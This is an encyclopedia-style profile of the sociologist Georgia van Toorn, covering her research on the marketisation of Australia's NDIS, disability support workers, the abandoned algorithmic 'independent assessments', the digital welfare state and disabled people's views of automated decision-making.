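# Georgia van Toorn: research on disability policy and automated decision-making in Australia

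## Education, doctoral research and early work on the NDIS, 2012–2022

Georgia van Toorn is a political sociologist who studies how governments fund and ration support for disabled people, and what happens when computers take over part of that work. The UNSW Sydney staff page *Dr Georgia Van Toorn* lists van Toorn as a Senior Lecturer in the School of Social Sciences. Van Toorn is also an Associate Investigator at ADM+S, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, which spans several Australian universities. For most of the first decade of research, before turning to algorithms, van Toorn wrote about why governments began to give disabled people budgets instead of services, and how this affected the services and their staff.

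### The NDIS and the terms around it

Much of this research concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), Australia's public scheme that funds individual support for people with significant and permanent disability. Parliament passed the NDIS Act in 2013 under a Labor government, with the conservative Coalition's support. Income and wealth do not affect eligibility. According to van Toorn's chapter in *Designing Social Service Markets* (2022), applicants must have a permanent impairment that substantially reduces their "functional capacity" (what a person can do in areas such as mobility and self-care) and requires lifelong support. Roughly one in ten disabled Australians qualifies, which in 2022 was about 535,000 people. Each participant has a plan, and the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), the government body that runs the scheme, approves the supports it judges "reasonable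 and necessary". Participants can manage the money themselves or have an NDIA planner or outside broker manage it.

Before the NDIS, state and territory governments ran disability services themselves or contracted organisations to run them. Individualised funding replaces block grants to providers with a budget for each disabled person, who spends it on services they choose. Once every user has a budget, providers have to compete for customers, and reorganising a public service in this way is called marketisation. Individualised funding and marketisation usually occur together, but a government could give people budgets and still keep public services for them to choose from. Much of van Toorn's criticism is directed at Australian governments for giving up those public services.

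Van Toorn works from the disability movement's social model of disability, which holds that social and environmental barriers, not the body alone, produce disability. In *Disability and neoliberalism with Dr Georgia van Toorn*, an interview by the political economist Ben Richardson, van Toorn recommends the model to other political economists because it treats disablement as a form of oppression that stems partly from how capitalism organises society.

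Two more terms appear mostly in the later research. Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of computer systems, from simple scoring rules to machine learning, to assist, shape or replace human decisions. Robodebt was an automated Australian debt-recovery scheme that wrongly issued debts to welfare recipients by averaging their income, and it influences Australian debates about ADM in welfare.

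### Training and first posts

Van Toorn completed honours in social research and policy in 2012, receiving the University Medal, and won a joint PhD scholarship the next year. The doctorate, from the University of Glasgow and UNSW, is dated 2019. The catalogue entry for the thesis, *The new political economy of disability*, gives 2018. Karen Soldatic, a disability scholar at Western Sydney University, co-supervised it. The entry also lists Natasha Cortis of UNSW's Social Policy Research Centre and Nicholas Watson of Glasgow, presumably the other supervisors.

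Van Toorn's subsequent posts are harder to date. An author profile at The Conversation lists a position at the Social Policy Research Centre before ADM+S, which combined academic research with commissioned work for governments and non-government organisations. The thesis entry gives the centre as van Toorn's address in 2018, and the centre published van Toorn's reports in 2020. But the author note for the 2021 book, reproduced by the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln, describes van Toorn as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Sydney working on the history of Australian sociology. The most likely order is the Social Policy Research Centre, then Sydney around 2020 or 2021, then ADM+S, though the posts may have overlapped.

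Van Toorn was publishing well before finishing the doctorate, mostly with Soldatic and Leanne Dowse. According to UNSW's *Select Publications*, Soldatic led a 2014 paper on intellectual disability and marginalisation under the NDIS, and Dowse led a 2016 paper on the extent of violence against disabled women in Australia. Van Toorn led a 2015 paper with Soldatic on welfare and disability rights in Sweden, and a 2016 paper with Dowse on evidence-based policy. Spurway was first author of a 2017 study of Aboriginal people with disabilities in the West Kimberley, and Soldatic and van Toorn were among the co-authors.

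### *The New Political Economy of Disability*

The thesis became a book, *The New Political Economy of Disability*, which Routledge published in 2021. It starts from the fact that individualised funding came out of the disability movement. This is awkward for critics of neoliberalism (the turn since the 1980s towards markets, small government and personal responsibility), who tend to argue that right-wing governments and their advisers impose market reforms.

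Activists and market reformers backed the same policy for different reasons. For many disabled people, the post-war welfare state had meant life in an institution, exclusion from school and work, and no say over the support the state offered. They hoped that receiving cash instead would give them control. A government that wanted to run fewer services saw the same payments as a way to create competition among providers and a respectable way to stop providing services itself.

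Van Toorn takes the theory from the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, who applied it to feminism. In Fraser's account, mainstream feminists won rights and recognition in the 1960s and 1970s, when social democracy was the norm and the paternalistic welfare state was the obvious target. After the economy changed, feminists went on criticising paternalism while market reformers cut the state, and the feminist criticism gave the cuts a moral force they would otherwise have lacked. Fraser called this a "dangerous liaison".

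Van Toorn sees the same pattern in disability politics. Advocates borrowed the language of consumer choice to win their case, which made markets look like liberation. Van Toorn insists to Richardson that they were not dupes. They used neoliberal language selectively and for their own ends, and nobody in the movement set out to reduce autonomy to consumer choice. *Neoliberalism’s friends, foes and fellow travellers* (van Toorn, 2021) extends this argument into a criticism of the "policy mobilities" approach, which the geographer Jamie Peck helped to develop and which studies how policies travel between countries and change on the way. Van Toorn argues that researchers using this approach focused so heavily on neoliberalism as a project of the Right that they overlooked the transnational Left's role in spreading market policies abroad. Some on the Left backed those policies out of concern for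 minority rights and because the welfare state left people so little choice.

To show this, van Toorn traced the policy through England, Scotland and Australia, using documents and 30 semi-structured interviews with disability activists, people in civil society organisations and policymakers. Her fieldwork included nine months in Britain, based at the Strathclyde Centre for Disability Research in Glasgow. The English chapters run from John Major's Conservative government through the New Labour years. Scottish policy emphasised human rights and social participation much more, but financial concerns still prevailed. In a review of the book, Malhotra, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, cites its figure of eleven per cent in cuts over the four years before Scotland's self-directed support law took effect in 2014. In Control, an English organisation that promoted personal budgets, began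 with a commitment to equality but had to rank people's claims as budgets shrank.

Van Toorn interviewed mainly people with standing in their organisations, several of whom received individualised funding themselves. They were well placed to explain how advocates reasoned and whom they lobbied, but not how the policy affected people without their education or contacts. Van Toorn concedes that the book is not a study of lived experience. One prominent Scottish activist told her of spending two weeks stuck upstairs at home because the contractor had no parts for a broken wheelchair lift. The story illustrates a problem with outsourcing but has little to do with personal budgets, because the government had picked the contractor.

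Van Toorn also faced the question of whether a non-disabled researcher should criticise a policy that disabled people had fought for. Van Toorn worried about undermining the movement, and responded by quoting the interviewees at length. As an alternative, Van Toorn proposes publicly funded services that disabled people help to design and also own and control, similar to Australia's Aboriginal-controlled organisations. The interview with Richardson leaves open how such services would deal with the old complaint about paternalism in practice.

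Malhotra reviewed the book warmly, praising it for comparing three countries and for examining the movement's own dealings with neoliberalism, which few disability scholars had done. Malhotra's one reservation was that the book does not discuss the economic conditions of the workers who provide the care.

### The workforce studies with Natasha Cortis

Van Toorn had already studied those workers by the time the book came out, in a project led by Cortis. The main report, Cortis and van Toorn's *Working in new disability markets* (2020), is based on an online survey of disability workers in March 2020. According to a notice of the same title from SCIA, a disability organisation, 2,341 workers responded. The survey covered hours, staffing, pay, job security, supervision, training, online platforms, safety, and workers' views of the NDIS.

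Just over a quarter of the workers believed that the NDIS provided quality support for participants, and one in five agreed that it had been a positive experience for them as workers. Over half worked less than full time across multiple jobs. Most did vital tasks in unpaid time. Employers rarely paid for travel between clients or gave training in paid hours. Workers complained of too little supervision, and the supervisors who answered agreed, saying they had too many people to supervise properly.

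The Health Services Union, the Australian Services Union and the United Workers Union together paid $33,000 for the survey and helped to design the questionnaire. The United Workers Union's *Largest survey of disability workers finds poor workforce conditions* says the unions commissioned the study. It adds that a quarter of the workforce did not intend to be in the sector in five years, and mentions the unions' submissions to a parliamentary committee on working conditions. The funders therefore had a direct interest in the answers, especially those on pay and hours, which unions bargain over.

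The survey probably over-represents workers with grievances, because people choose whether to fill in an online survey and the aggrieved are more likely to do so. If the unions circulated the link, which seems probable, their members will be over-represented too. A large sample, here 2,341 people, does not correct that kind of bias, so SCIA's claim that the findings "accurately reflect" the views of disability workers is too strong. The percentages are best read as describing the respondents, and the national figures may be somewhat milder. The funding is no reason to think that Cortis and van Toorn misreported anything.

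A Victorian Government study of disability workers provides a partial check on the national survey. *Who took part in the research in 2020?* reports that most respondents belonged to a union, as in the national survey. The study surveyed 752 workers that year and found that positive views of the NDIS had risen, so a heavily unionised sample does not necessarily produce negative views. The two surveys asked different questions, and opinion can improve from a low base, so the Victorian result does not overturn the national one, but it does make the most pessimistic reading of "one in five" harder to sustain.

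The timing also let Cortis and van Toorn study the pandemic early, in a companion report on COVID-19 that drew on data from the same month. *Australian disability workers fear a lack of support for the sector* (Gray, 2020) relayed its main finding, that workers feared an outbreak would hit them hard because the sector had so little support. In March 2023, the Disability Royal Commission, the federal inquiry into violence, abuse, neglect and exploitation of disabled people, published Cortis and van Toorn's main report as an exhibit.

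Two journal articles came out of the same survey. The first, Cortis and van Toorn's *Safeguarding in Australia’s new disability markets* (2022), reports that almost half of the workers knew of harms to clients in the past year, and three in five thought their employer's safety and incident-reporting procedures were inadequate. Because several colleagues may know of the same incident, the first figure does not measure the share of clients who came to harm. It is more useful as evidence about the workplace, because workers who see harm and distrust the reporting system are badly placed to prevent the next case.

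Cortis and van Toorn blame what they call meta-regulation, in which government sets standards and then relies on providers to police themselves. Workers' accounts suggested that this lets providers put finances first and tolerate high safety risks. The researchers propose both tighter external rules and a shift in power between workers and managers. That conclusion suits the funders, which doesn't make it wrong, but a survey of workers alone was unlikely to capture managers' views.

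Van Toorn led the second article, which has the more original idea. In *Marketisation and Regulatory Labour in Frontline Disability Work*, which UNSW lists under 2022, Van Toorn and Cortis (2023) argue that support workers do a fair part of the regulating in a market that supposedly regulates itself. They coin "regulatory labour" for the tasks that keep the regulatory system going. Documenting an incident would be an example. These tasks are mixed in with care, but they are a different kind of work, and often nobody recognises or pays for them. Workers sometimes resist them. When they do comply, they absorb risks and failures that would otherwise fall on the provider or the state. If that is right, part of the market's apparent efficiency comes from shifting work and risk onto low-paid workers.

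### How the NDIS became a market

*Marketisation in disability services*, the 2022 chapter, traces how Australia arrived at this arrangement. It is van Toorn's only contribution to the volume, which Gabrielle Meagher, Adam Stebbing and Diana Perche edited. Van Toorn argues that the NDIS combines two conflicting ideas. Social insurance is collective and centred on the state, while individualised funding delivers support one person at a time through a market. A later essay, Arena's *Can the NDIS survive its own success?*, adopts this diagnosis.

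Bruce Bonyhady, an economist and former chair of a large disability provider, outlined the national insurance proposal that led to the NDIS. Delegates took it to the government's Australia 2020 Summit in 2008. Everyone who was born with a disability or acquired one before 65 would have a right to individual support, subject to eligibility rules. Funding would be based on a person's needs over their lifetime and would not depend on the annual budget. An expert group that included Bonyhady recommended a feasibility study. The government assigned the study to the Productivity Commission, its advisory body on economic reform, whose purpose is to promote competition.

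During the Commission's inquiry of 2010–11, the emphasis shifted to consumer choice, and advocates changed their language to match. Until then In Control Australia, founded in 2008 on the English model, had mostly been bringing in evidence from abroad. One of its founders, whom van Toorn calls Jane, described passing British material to senior officials and hosting a roundtable for people from the Treasury and the prime minister's department. "We knew more than government," Jane recalled. The Commission's report later cited all the major evaluations of individualised funding that In Control had carried out in Britain. By 2010 In Control Australia was telling the inquiry that the policy would create a competitive marketplace in which organisations would "grow or fail" depending on how well they met customers' demands.

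This is close to the best evidence possible that an idea travelled from one country to another, since it includes a named network, a dated submission and citations in the receiving country. Van Toorn's other measure is weaker. She counted 597 uses of the words "consumer" and "choice" in transcripts of 23 public hearings. But the count combines commissioners and witnesses, and the Commission's own issues paper had already framed the inquiry in those terms, so people may just have been repeating its language.

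The market would probably have come without the advocates. Van Toorn more or less says so, since marketisation and privatisation were already under way when the campaign began. The advocates gave the market legitimacy. They helped to build support across political lines, and they made it awkward to oppose a market that disabled people seemed to be asking for. This is a smaller claim than saying the movement caused marketisation, and it is easier to defend.

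In New South Wales, this legitimacy helped justify privatisation. The state had directly provided about 40 per cent of disability services. Under its agreement with the federal government, it transferred all of them to the non-government sector, along with specialist housing. It sold its home care service to a private health insurer for $114 million in 2015, and by May 2018 it had moved 9,500 jobs out of the public sector. A senior state official defended these changes to van Toorn as being in disabled people's interests, saying that governments were "too slow and frankly too inefficient" and that a provider with 40 per cent of the market was crowding out variety.

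Disability advocates objected that somebody has to take the people whom no business wants. Van Toorn's example is a 20-year-old Victorian man with autism and an intellectual disability who spent three months in jail on remand. He had an NDIS budget of $1.5 million a year, but no provider would take him on. Legal Aid lawyers, who had four other clients in the same position, said that providers were turning such people away as a "business risk". Van Toorn argues that the market was working as designed, not failing, because firms that must make a surplus avoid customers who threaten it. A handful of cases cannot show how common the problem is, but the official's argument still fails, because even $1.5 million a year bought the man no choice once the state had stopped being the provider of last resort.

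Opinion has since moved some way towards van Toorn's view. The Productivity Commission's *Delivering on the promise of the NDIS* concedes that "largely unregulated markets" have too often failed to raise quality or drive innovation. The Commission had expected competition to do both. In *The NDIS's original sin*, Reeders (2026) blames the Commission's design for the scheme's runaway cost.

The cost of the NDIS was already the main worry when van Toorn finished the chapter. In 2021 the NDIA raised its forecast for 2030 from 582,860 participants to 870,761, with spending to reach $60.3 billion, and did not publish the assumptions behind the new number. The Coalition government used such projections to justify independent assessments, its plan to have contractors and an algorithm decide who could join the scheme and how much funding they received. It dropped the plan in 2021 after disability,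 legal and medical groups opposed it.

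## Research at ADM+S on how algorithms classify disability, 2021–2026

Van Toorn's next body of work examined how governments turn disability into scores and categories that a computer can use to ration support. Its main case was the abandoned plan for independent assessments. She did this work at ADM+S, which brings together researchers from the humanities, the social sciences and technology, and has a group at UNSW. The Australian Research Council is funding the centre from 2019 to 2026, according to the UNSW Disability Innovation Institute's *Annual Review 2021*.

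Van Toorn was a postdoctoral fellow at ADM+S by November 2021. She was still a research fellow in April 2023, when *Dr Georgia van Toorn awarded three-month fellowship* (Dela Cruz, 2023) announced her stay at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab. By early 2024 she was a lecturer in UNSW's School of Social Sciences and an Associate Investigator at ADM+S, according to the host's introduction in the UNSW Disability Innovation Institute's podcast *Disability, Automated Decision Making and Policy* (2024). She therefore became a lecturer in 2023 or very early in 2024, and was promoted to Senior Lecturer later.

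The host was Jackie Leach Scully, the institute's director and van Toorn's most frequent co-author on disability and algorithms. She and van Toorn wanted to study systems that governments use on disabled people, often without their knowledge, whereas most writing on disability and technology is about whether disabled people can use a device.

Van Toorn had already described some of these systems in 2021, in an appendix to a submission that Coco, Harpur and colleagues at ADM+S made to the United Nations. In the US state of Arkansas, an algorithm used a questionnaire to sort people into categories of need, each with a standard number of home care hours. A difference of one or two points on a single question could reduce a person's care by dozens of hours a month, and neither the people assessed nor the contractors asking the questions knew the rules. In Britain, officials formally made the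 final decision on a disability unemployment benefit, but a 2010 review found that they followed the computer-generated recommendation from Atos, a contractor, in 98 per cent of cases. Some of that agreement may mean that the recommendations were sound, but officials who depart from them so rarely are not much of a safeguard.

### The plan for independent assessments

Under the existing NDIS process, an applicant's own doctor or specialist gave an opinion on how severe the disability was. The NDIA used a rating based on that opinion as one input to its decision. Van Toorn and Scully (2023) describe the alternative the government wanted in *Unveiling algorithmic power*.

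A health professional under government contract would meet the applicant and work through standard questionnaires. One of these was the World Health Organization Disability Assessment Schedule (WHODAS), which covers six areas: cognition, mobility, self-care, getting along with people, life activities and participation. Each answer carries a score, and the total places the person's disability on a scale from "none" to "extreme". The NDIA would feed the scores into a computer program along with details such as age. The program would match the applicant to one of 400 profiles, each grouping participants of similar age, type of disability and functional capacity. It would use that match to determine whether the applicant could join the scheme and, if so, how much funding to allot. A senior NDIA official interviewed for the study described the last step: "algorithm runs. Spits out what the budget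 should be."

The NDIS had almost 500,000 participants at the time, so an average profile would have covered about 1,250 people. A profile that broad may be good enough for a first estimate of someone's budget, but it would be very rough as a final figure, so it mattered a great deal how freely a planner could change the estimate.

Ministers and officials defended the plan mainly as fairer, saying that one standard assessment would make funding more consistent and reduce regional differences. The NDIA also thought that treating doctors tended to exaggerate their patients' disabilities to help them get funding. The minister thought the scheme relied too much on public servants' empathy and wanted less "sympathy bias". Van Toorn and Scully add that the government was trying to control spending.

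Critics usually gave the consistency argument less credit than it deserves. It is unfair if two people with the same needs get different budgets because one has a more generous doctor. But a standard questionnaire only ensures that people who give the same answers get the same score, not that the score matches their needs. The NDIA adopted questionnaires designed for clinics rather than for dividing up a budget, and it did not consult the people who would have to answer them.

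Every civil society organisation that appeared before the parliamentary inquiry into the plan opposed it, as did Bruce Bonyhady, a former chair of the scheme he had helped to create. He told the inquiry that choosing and weighting the questionnaires were matters of judgement, with "nothing scientific" about them. He also called the plan "exactly analogous" to robodebt and coined the word "roboplanning", which spread through the press and social media.

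The comparison with Robodebt worked politically, but it is not exact. Robodebt got people's fortnightly earnings wrong, and a payslip could prove the error. No document records how much support a person needs, so an error in a support budget would have been harder to expose. This is arguably a stronger objection than the one Bonyhady made.

When the government withdrew the plan, it cited the "concern and fear" caused by the prospect of automation. It thought the fears were unwarranted, but it lacked the political support to make the necessary change to the law. One advocate told the researchers that people had not responded so intensely since the campaign to create the NDIS.

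### *Unveiling algorithmic power*

Van Toorn was the study's first author. Between January and July 2022, the researchers interviewed eight people over Zoom: five representatives of disability organisations, two current or former NDIA staff, and one advocate who had also worked for the agency. They also used the record of the 2021 inquiry, which included 376 submissions and eight public hearings, and sorted the material into themes they identified as they read.

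Outsiders could not inspect the algorithm, so van Toorn and Scully studied what they call "imaginaries", the shared pictures people form of how a technology works or will work. Some were hopeful. The official who described the budget step expected the system to be simpler and more objective, and to save staff from talking to every participant each year. Most of the others were bleak, and van Toorn and Scully group the objections under three headings.

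The first is datafication, the conversion of people's lives and bodies into data. Critics said the questionnaires left out too much of a person's life. A representative of blind people said members who had tried the assessment found it too crude to show how blindness affected them. The representative also pointed out that deafness and blindness interact differently in each person who has both. An 18-year-old transgender witness objected to being "frozen in time".

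Witnesses from outback Western Australia gave the most concrete examples. One question was whether people washed their fruit, which made little sense for families who grew it or gathered it in the bush. Another was whether they took their shoes off indoors, but most children under 12 there do not wear shoes. These examples are better evidence than the general complaints about algorithms because, whatever formula the NDIA had in mind, weighting the answers could not fix a question that parents cannot sensibly answer.

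Coco and colleagues describe the same problem statistically, using an image from the inclusive design scholar Jutta Treviranus. If each person's needs are a point on a chart, about 80 per cent of the points cluster near the middle and the rest scatter towards the edges. Predictions from data can work well for people near the middle and badly for those towards the edges, where disabled people are more likely to be. The NDIA would have built its profiles only from disabled participants, which reduces the problem, but people with rare or multiple conditions would still have been outliers.

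The second heading is epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to people as knowers. In Fricker's account, listeners discount what someone says because of prejudice against that person's group. Van Toorn and Scully extend the idea to a system that assigns meaning to people's data without giving them a say. Many disabled people understand disability through the social model, while a functional capacity score locates it in the body. One First Nations witness said that traditional language has no word for disability, and others saw the assessment as forcing Aboriginal people into a Western way of thinking about it.

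This argument has two problems. First, WHODAS scores people on their own answers, so it does take their word on the questions it contains. The World Health Organization also defines disability in WHODAS as an interaction between a person and their environment, and participation is one of the six areas covered. Van Toorn and Scully acknowledge the definition but reply that the focus on functional capacity overrides it. Second, the comparison with the old process is weak, because that process relied heavily on a doctor's opinion and did not fit the social model well either. The complaint about epistemic injustice applies to most official tests of disability, automated or not, and van Toorn and Scully accept that the NDIS was already sorting people by diagnosis and other medical data.

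The third heading, distributive injustice, concerns money. An inaccurate score of a person's disability will also lead to an inaccurate estimate of the support they need. Bonyhady's example was the question "Can you dress yourself independently?", which many people cannot answer with yes or no. Someone who can dress themselves on good days, or if they have an hour, or with a relative nearby, has to choose one answer, and their budget depends on it.

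Van Toorn and Scully illustrate the argument with a hypothetical person whose brain injury is rated "mild" on WHODAS but whose impairment is made worse by poverty, partner violence or trauma from prison. The planned system would use the score to match this person to a profile of people with similar injuries and scores, then assign the typical budget for that profile. The poverty and violence would not count. If the NDIS did recognise them, it would owe the person more. Van Toorn and Scully therefore argue that the omission need not be a design flaw, because a government that wants to limit spending has an incentive to use a measure that leaves such things out.

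WHODAS measures how people function, whatever the cause, so if violence has left someone less able to concentrate or leave the house, the score should reflect part of that effect. The argument is stronger for two people who have the same score but live in different circumstances, say one with a supportive family and one alone in unsafe housing. They need different amounts of paid support, and the score would not show this. Reasonable people will disagree about whether a disability scheme should pay for all the effects of poverty.

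The claim about incentives is plausible, but the article cites no document showing that anyone at the NDIA chose a measure because of what it left out. The evidence from Arkansas comes closer to showing such a motive. The contractor behind the state's second automated system had set out to save $835 million, and 23 per cent of applicants in 2019 lost support they had previously been entitled to, according to van Toorn in the UN submission.

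These findings do not show how accurate the Australian system would have been. The system was never introduced, and the NDIA did not publish the variables, their weights or the make-up of the 400 profiles. About 4,270 people volunteered for assessments in two pilots between 2019 and 2021, but the study's evidence about their experiences came mainly from disability organisations that opposed the plan. People who write to a parliamentary inquiry usually do so to object. Applicants who might have gained from a standard assessment, such as those without a doctor willing to write a persuasive report, had less reason to take part and no organisation speaking for them. Testing accuracy would require comparing the algorithm's budgets with those that skilled planners set after getting to know the same people.

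Van Toorn and Scully wanted to know how people understood the plan and why it frightened them, and the inquiry record is a good source for this. They did not set out to test whether those fears were justified. The government's claim that the system would be fairer was also untested.

### The algorithms already in use

The NDIS continued to use algorithms after the plan was withdrawn. On the podcast with the UNSW Disability Innovation Institute, van Toorn said that the NDIA uses a person's impairment, age and location to generate a "typical support package", an estimate of what people in that category usually require. Staff are supposed to adjust it after talking to the person, but some lack the time or training and rely on the template, so participants receive plans unrelated to the conversation they had. Van Toorn said that others get very good plans. She also cited plans with the wrong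 name on them as evidence of automatic generation, though a planner copying an old document could make the same mistake.

Van Toorn concluded that automated decision-making cannot be justified to decide funding for social support, health care or home care, where a cut can push someone into an institution. Her reasons were that the harm is severe and no one can be held responsible. By that reasoning, a tool that only advises an accountable planner might be acceptable. The British figure of 98 per cent is the best reason to doubt that such a tool would remain only advisory in a busy office.

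Van Toorn returned to the subject in *Decoding the algorithmic operations of Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme*, an article with Terry Carney, who had written about the illegality of robodebt. UNSW lists it as a 2025 article in the *Australian Journal of Social Issues*, with van Toorn as first author.

### Nadia, the digital assistant

The NDIA had tried a very different kind of automation some years earlier. Nadia was a "digital human", a chatbot that disabled people helped design to answer questions about the NDIS. Fishenden's *Nadia Book Review* says Marie Johnson led the project. Nadia never reached full operation. Headlines on iTnews' *NDIA* page show that by October 2017 work had stopped for months and the government had delayed trials until the next year. The chatbot was still on hold in December 2018.

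Accounts differ on why the chatbot project failed. Coco and colleagues blame technological problems and a shortage of training data. Johnson (2023), in *Nadia*, endorses an article in the *Canberra Disability Review* that calls the project a revolution "lost in the aftermath of Robodebt". Johnson was defending her own project and had a forthcoming book about it. But both explanations could be true, because an agency nervous about automation will be less patient with a chatbot that is behind schedule.

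The title of van Toorn's 2024 article on the project, *Inclusion interrupted*, fits what happened. Disabled people helped design Nadia, but co-design gave them no vote on whether to finish it, and the NDIA made that decision. Even if Nadia had succeeded, that would not have shown that co-design works for budgets. An assistant that answers questions can improve for everyone at once, but when a formula divides a fixed amount of money, more for one group is likely to mean less for another, and the people designing it would have to argue about who gets less.

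### The digital welfare state

Van Toorn's other papers from these years place the NDIS within the "digital welfare state", a term for governments' use of data and automation to decide who gets help and to police those who receive it. In a 2019 report to the United Nations, Philip Alston, then its expert on extreme poverty, warned that such systems were turning welfare from a right into a bureaucratic process. Van Toorn, Henman and Soldatic (2024), in *Introduction to the digital welfare state*, opened a special issue of the *Journal of Sociology* on the subject. They stress power and human agency, including the labour of the people who keep digital welfare running. This attention to labour continues van Toorn's earlier work with Cortis on the unseen tasks of support workers, and it also fits the NDIS, where contractors would have asked the questions and planners still have to correct the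 templates.

Van Toorn and Soldatic published *Disablism, racism and the spectre of eugenics in digital welfare* in the same journal in 2024. They argue that today's welfare databases have roots in eugenics, the movement that ranked people by supposed hereditary worth and tried to control who had children. Eugenicists collected data on populations to classify them. Van Toorn and Soldatic examine automated decisions in child welfare, immigration and disability benefits, and conclude that these systems perpetuate hierarchies of race and disability that eugenics first shaped.

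A shared history with eugenics does not show that a system is eugenic now. Eugenicists also developed much of modern statistics, but using a correlation does not make a clinical trial eugenic. The claim is easiest to accept for immigration, where governments have openly selected people by race and health, and hardest for disability benefits, because a formula that gives more money to people with greater impairments works against the aim of eugenics. Van Toorn and Soldatic are more convincing when they say that such systems sort people into the deserving and the undeserving, but poor relief did that long before eugenics existed.

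Van Toorn was second author of two papers in 2026. *The Digital Welfare State: Conceptual limits and possibilities*, led by Wilcock and published in *Big Data & Society*, is about the concept of the digital welfare state. *Beyond Robodebt*, led by Coleman-Hicks, is about how the media portrayed welfare and fraud before and after the royal commission into the Robodebt scheme. According to Scimex's *From 'cheats' to 'victims'*, the researchers compared 42 news articles from 2016 and 2023. The 2016 coverage mostly presented people with robodebts as cheats. By 2023, journalists were calling them victims and were much more likely to quote them.

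The researchers credit advocacy, and efforts to get people with direct experience into the news, with helping to challenge the stereotype, but 42 articles from two separate years cannot establish that. By 2023 the government had conceded that robodebt was unlawful and a royal commission was investigating it, so reporters had good reason to change their tone even without the advocates. The advocates probably also helped bring about the commission, so their influence on the coverage is real but very hard to measure.

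## Studies of disabled people's views of automation and their organised responses, 2022–2025

Most of the evidence in *Unveiling algorithmic power* came from organisations fighting one plan. For their next study, van Toorn and Scully worked with Sandra Gendera of UNSW's Social Policy Research Centre to ask disabled and non-disabled members of the public about automation in several parts of life.

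### The discussion groups

Scully, van Toorn and Gendera (2025), in *Automating Misrecognition*, describe eight groups, totalling 42 people, that each met for about ninety minutes. Four groups each had six disabled people, two each had six people who did not describe themselves as disabled, and two each had three experts in automated decision-making or disability policy. A recruitment firm found the participants, and each received a $150 voucher.

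Scully had devised the method, called dialogue groups, for earlier research on the ethics of new technologies. The researchers gave each group basic facts about the technology and then one or more fictional cases. The four cases involved automated surveillance of an elderly person with dementia, a computer assessing eligibility for disability support, an employer using AI to evaluate job applicants, and an automated system assessing whether child welfare authorities should intervene in a family.

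The facilitator then changed the case step by step to find out which detail shifted people's judgment. Suppose a group accepts a sensor that alerts a woman's daughter but objects once it alerts a nursing home. The group is then objecting mainly to who is watching, rather than to the sensor. People can make these judgments without understanding the software. Because the researchers wrote the cases to bring out ethically troubling features, the discussions are a better guide to what people find wrong with automation than to how much they dislike it overall.

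### Three failures of recognition

All four groups of disabled people said that automated systems failed to recognise them. The non-disabled groups made at most two such remarks. In political philosophy, recognising people means acknowledging who they are and giving them equal respect. Nancy Fraser, whose work van Toorn had used in the 2021 book, is one of the main theorists of recognition.

The first failure is that automated systems tend to sort people by diagnosis, although the same diagnosis affects people differently depending on their home, their culture and how others treat them. A participant the researchers call Sarah felt disregarded after filling in an automated assessment in which "none of these questions fitted". On the UNSW Disability Innovation Institute podcast, van Toorn recalled participants saying that a hundred people with the same label would have a hundred sets of needs,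 so treating them identically would be equal but not just.

The second failure is to disregard what disabled people know about their own disability, which continues the 2023 article's argument about epistemic injustice. "Simon" had lived with depression and anxiety for years, yet staff at Centrelink, the government's welfare payments office, had insisted that nothing was wrong. Scully and colleagues accept that officials dismissed such accounts long before automation. Automation makes assessment more rigid, because a system with fixed categories may have nowhere to record unexpected information that a human assessor could at least write down.

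The third failure is harder to define. Participants wanted another human to acknowledge them as individuals, and doubted that software could do so. "David" said that "a computer sitting opposite you is not going to give you that sense".

Better technology would help with some of these problems. A language model can process a person's account in their own words and generate follow-up questions, so the complaint about missing categories applies much less to it than to a scored questionnaire. Scully and colleagues expect more sophisticated systems to allow more nuance but to be harder to inspect. Greater accuracy would not address David's complaint, which was not about wrong answers. It is unclear how much weight a welfare agency should give his complaint, though, since many people would prefer an accurate budget from a machine to a sympathetic conversation that ended in a cut.

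### Keeping a human in the decision

Most participants, disabled and non-disabled, wanted stronger laws and a mixture of human and machine, which engineers and ethicists call a "human in the loop" system. "Malik" wanted a human check because "mistakes can be made and things can be misjudged".

Some of the disabled participants wanted humans removed from decision-making. "Susan" firmly believed in "taking away the human element" from funding decisions because she had known people who missed out when a Centrelink worker disliked them. "Paula" hoped that a computer would not judge people by their appearance or voice. Simon, whose depression Centrelink staff had dismissed, said a computer assessor "can't be any worse". People in regular contact with welfare, health or disability services were more likely to have mixed feelings about human involvement.

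These participants were comparing the computer with officials they had dealt with, and they knew more about those officials than most critics of automation do, so ignorance of algorithmic bias is a poor explanation for their views. A program that never sees or hears an applicant cannot react to a face or an accent, but it can still be prejudiced in other ways. If developers train it on the same officials' past decisions, it may well learn to repeat them. The study did not test whether a computer would have treated anyone better, and applicants can seldom be sure why an official turned them down.

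Scully and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop can reduce some kinds of misrecognition but will not by itself prevent prejudice against disabled people. They cite automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without scrutiny, and experiments in which people meant to correct an algorithm sometimes used its decision as cover for their own bias. They suspect that participants who preferred a computer had been harmed by services designed for the majority. That is probably true, but it also means their preference is based on evidence.

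Van Toorn opposes automated decisions about care funding partly because nobody can be held to account for them. Susan complained that the officials who are supposed to be accountable were not. Requiring an official to sign off each decision would satisfy neither of them if the official is hurried or prejudiced. Written reasons and a new review by someone else would better address both objections.

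Internal review of automated NDIS decisions was in dispute by June 2026. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), a more senior officer currently reviews important NDIS decisions on request or as a matter of course, but a new Bill would remove this review for automated decisions and instead let the head of the NDIA override them at their discretion. In immigration, where a similar override replaces review of some visa decisions, officials use it only in highly exceptional circumstances.

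The study included only 24 disabled people, so it cannot show how common any of these opinions is among disabled Australians. People also influence one another in a group, so even within the study, the number who voiced an opinion is an unreliable guide to how many held it. The discussions do show that disabled people disagree about automation, and that some support it for considered reasons. The contrast with the non-disabled participants is suggestive, but there were only two non-disabled groups. Most participants also knew too little about AI for the researchers to separate faults in the data from faults in an algorithm's design, which need different remedies.

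### When automation seems more or less just

Van Toorn led the other 2025 paper, *This robot is dictating her next steps in life*, which examines how disabled participants distinguished more just uses of technology from less just ones. The participants gave most weight to a system's effects on people's self-determination, their caring relationships and the recognition of their identity, whereas writing on AI ethics mostly deals with accountability, transparency and fairness. They also cared about the political and economic reasons for automating.

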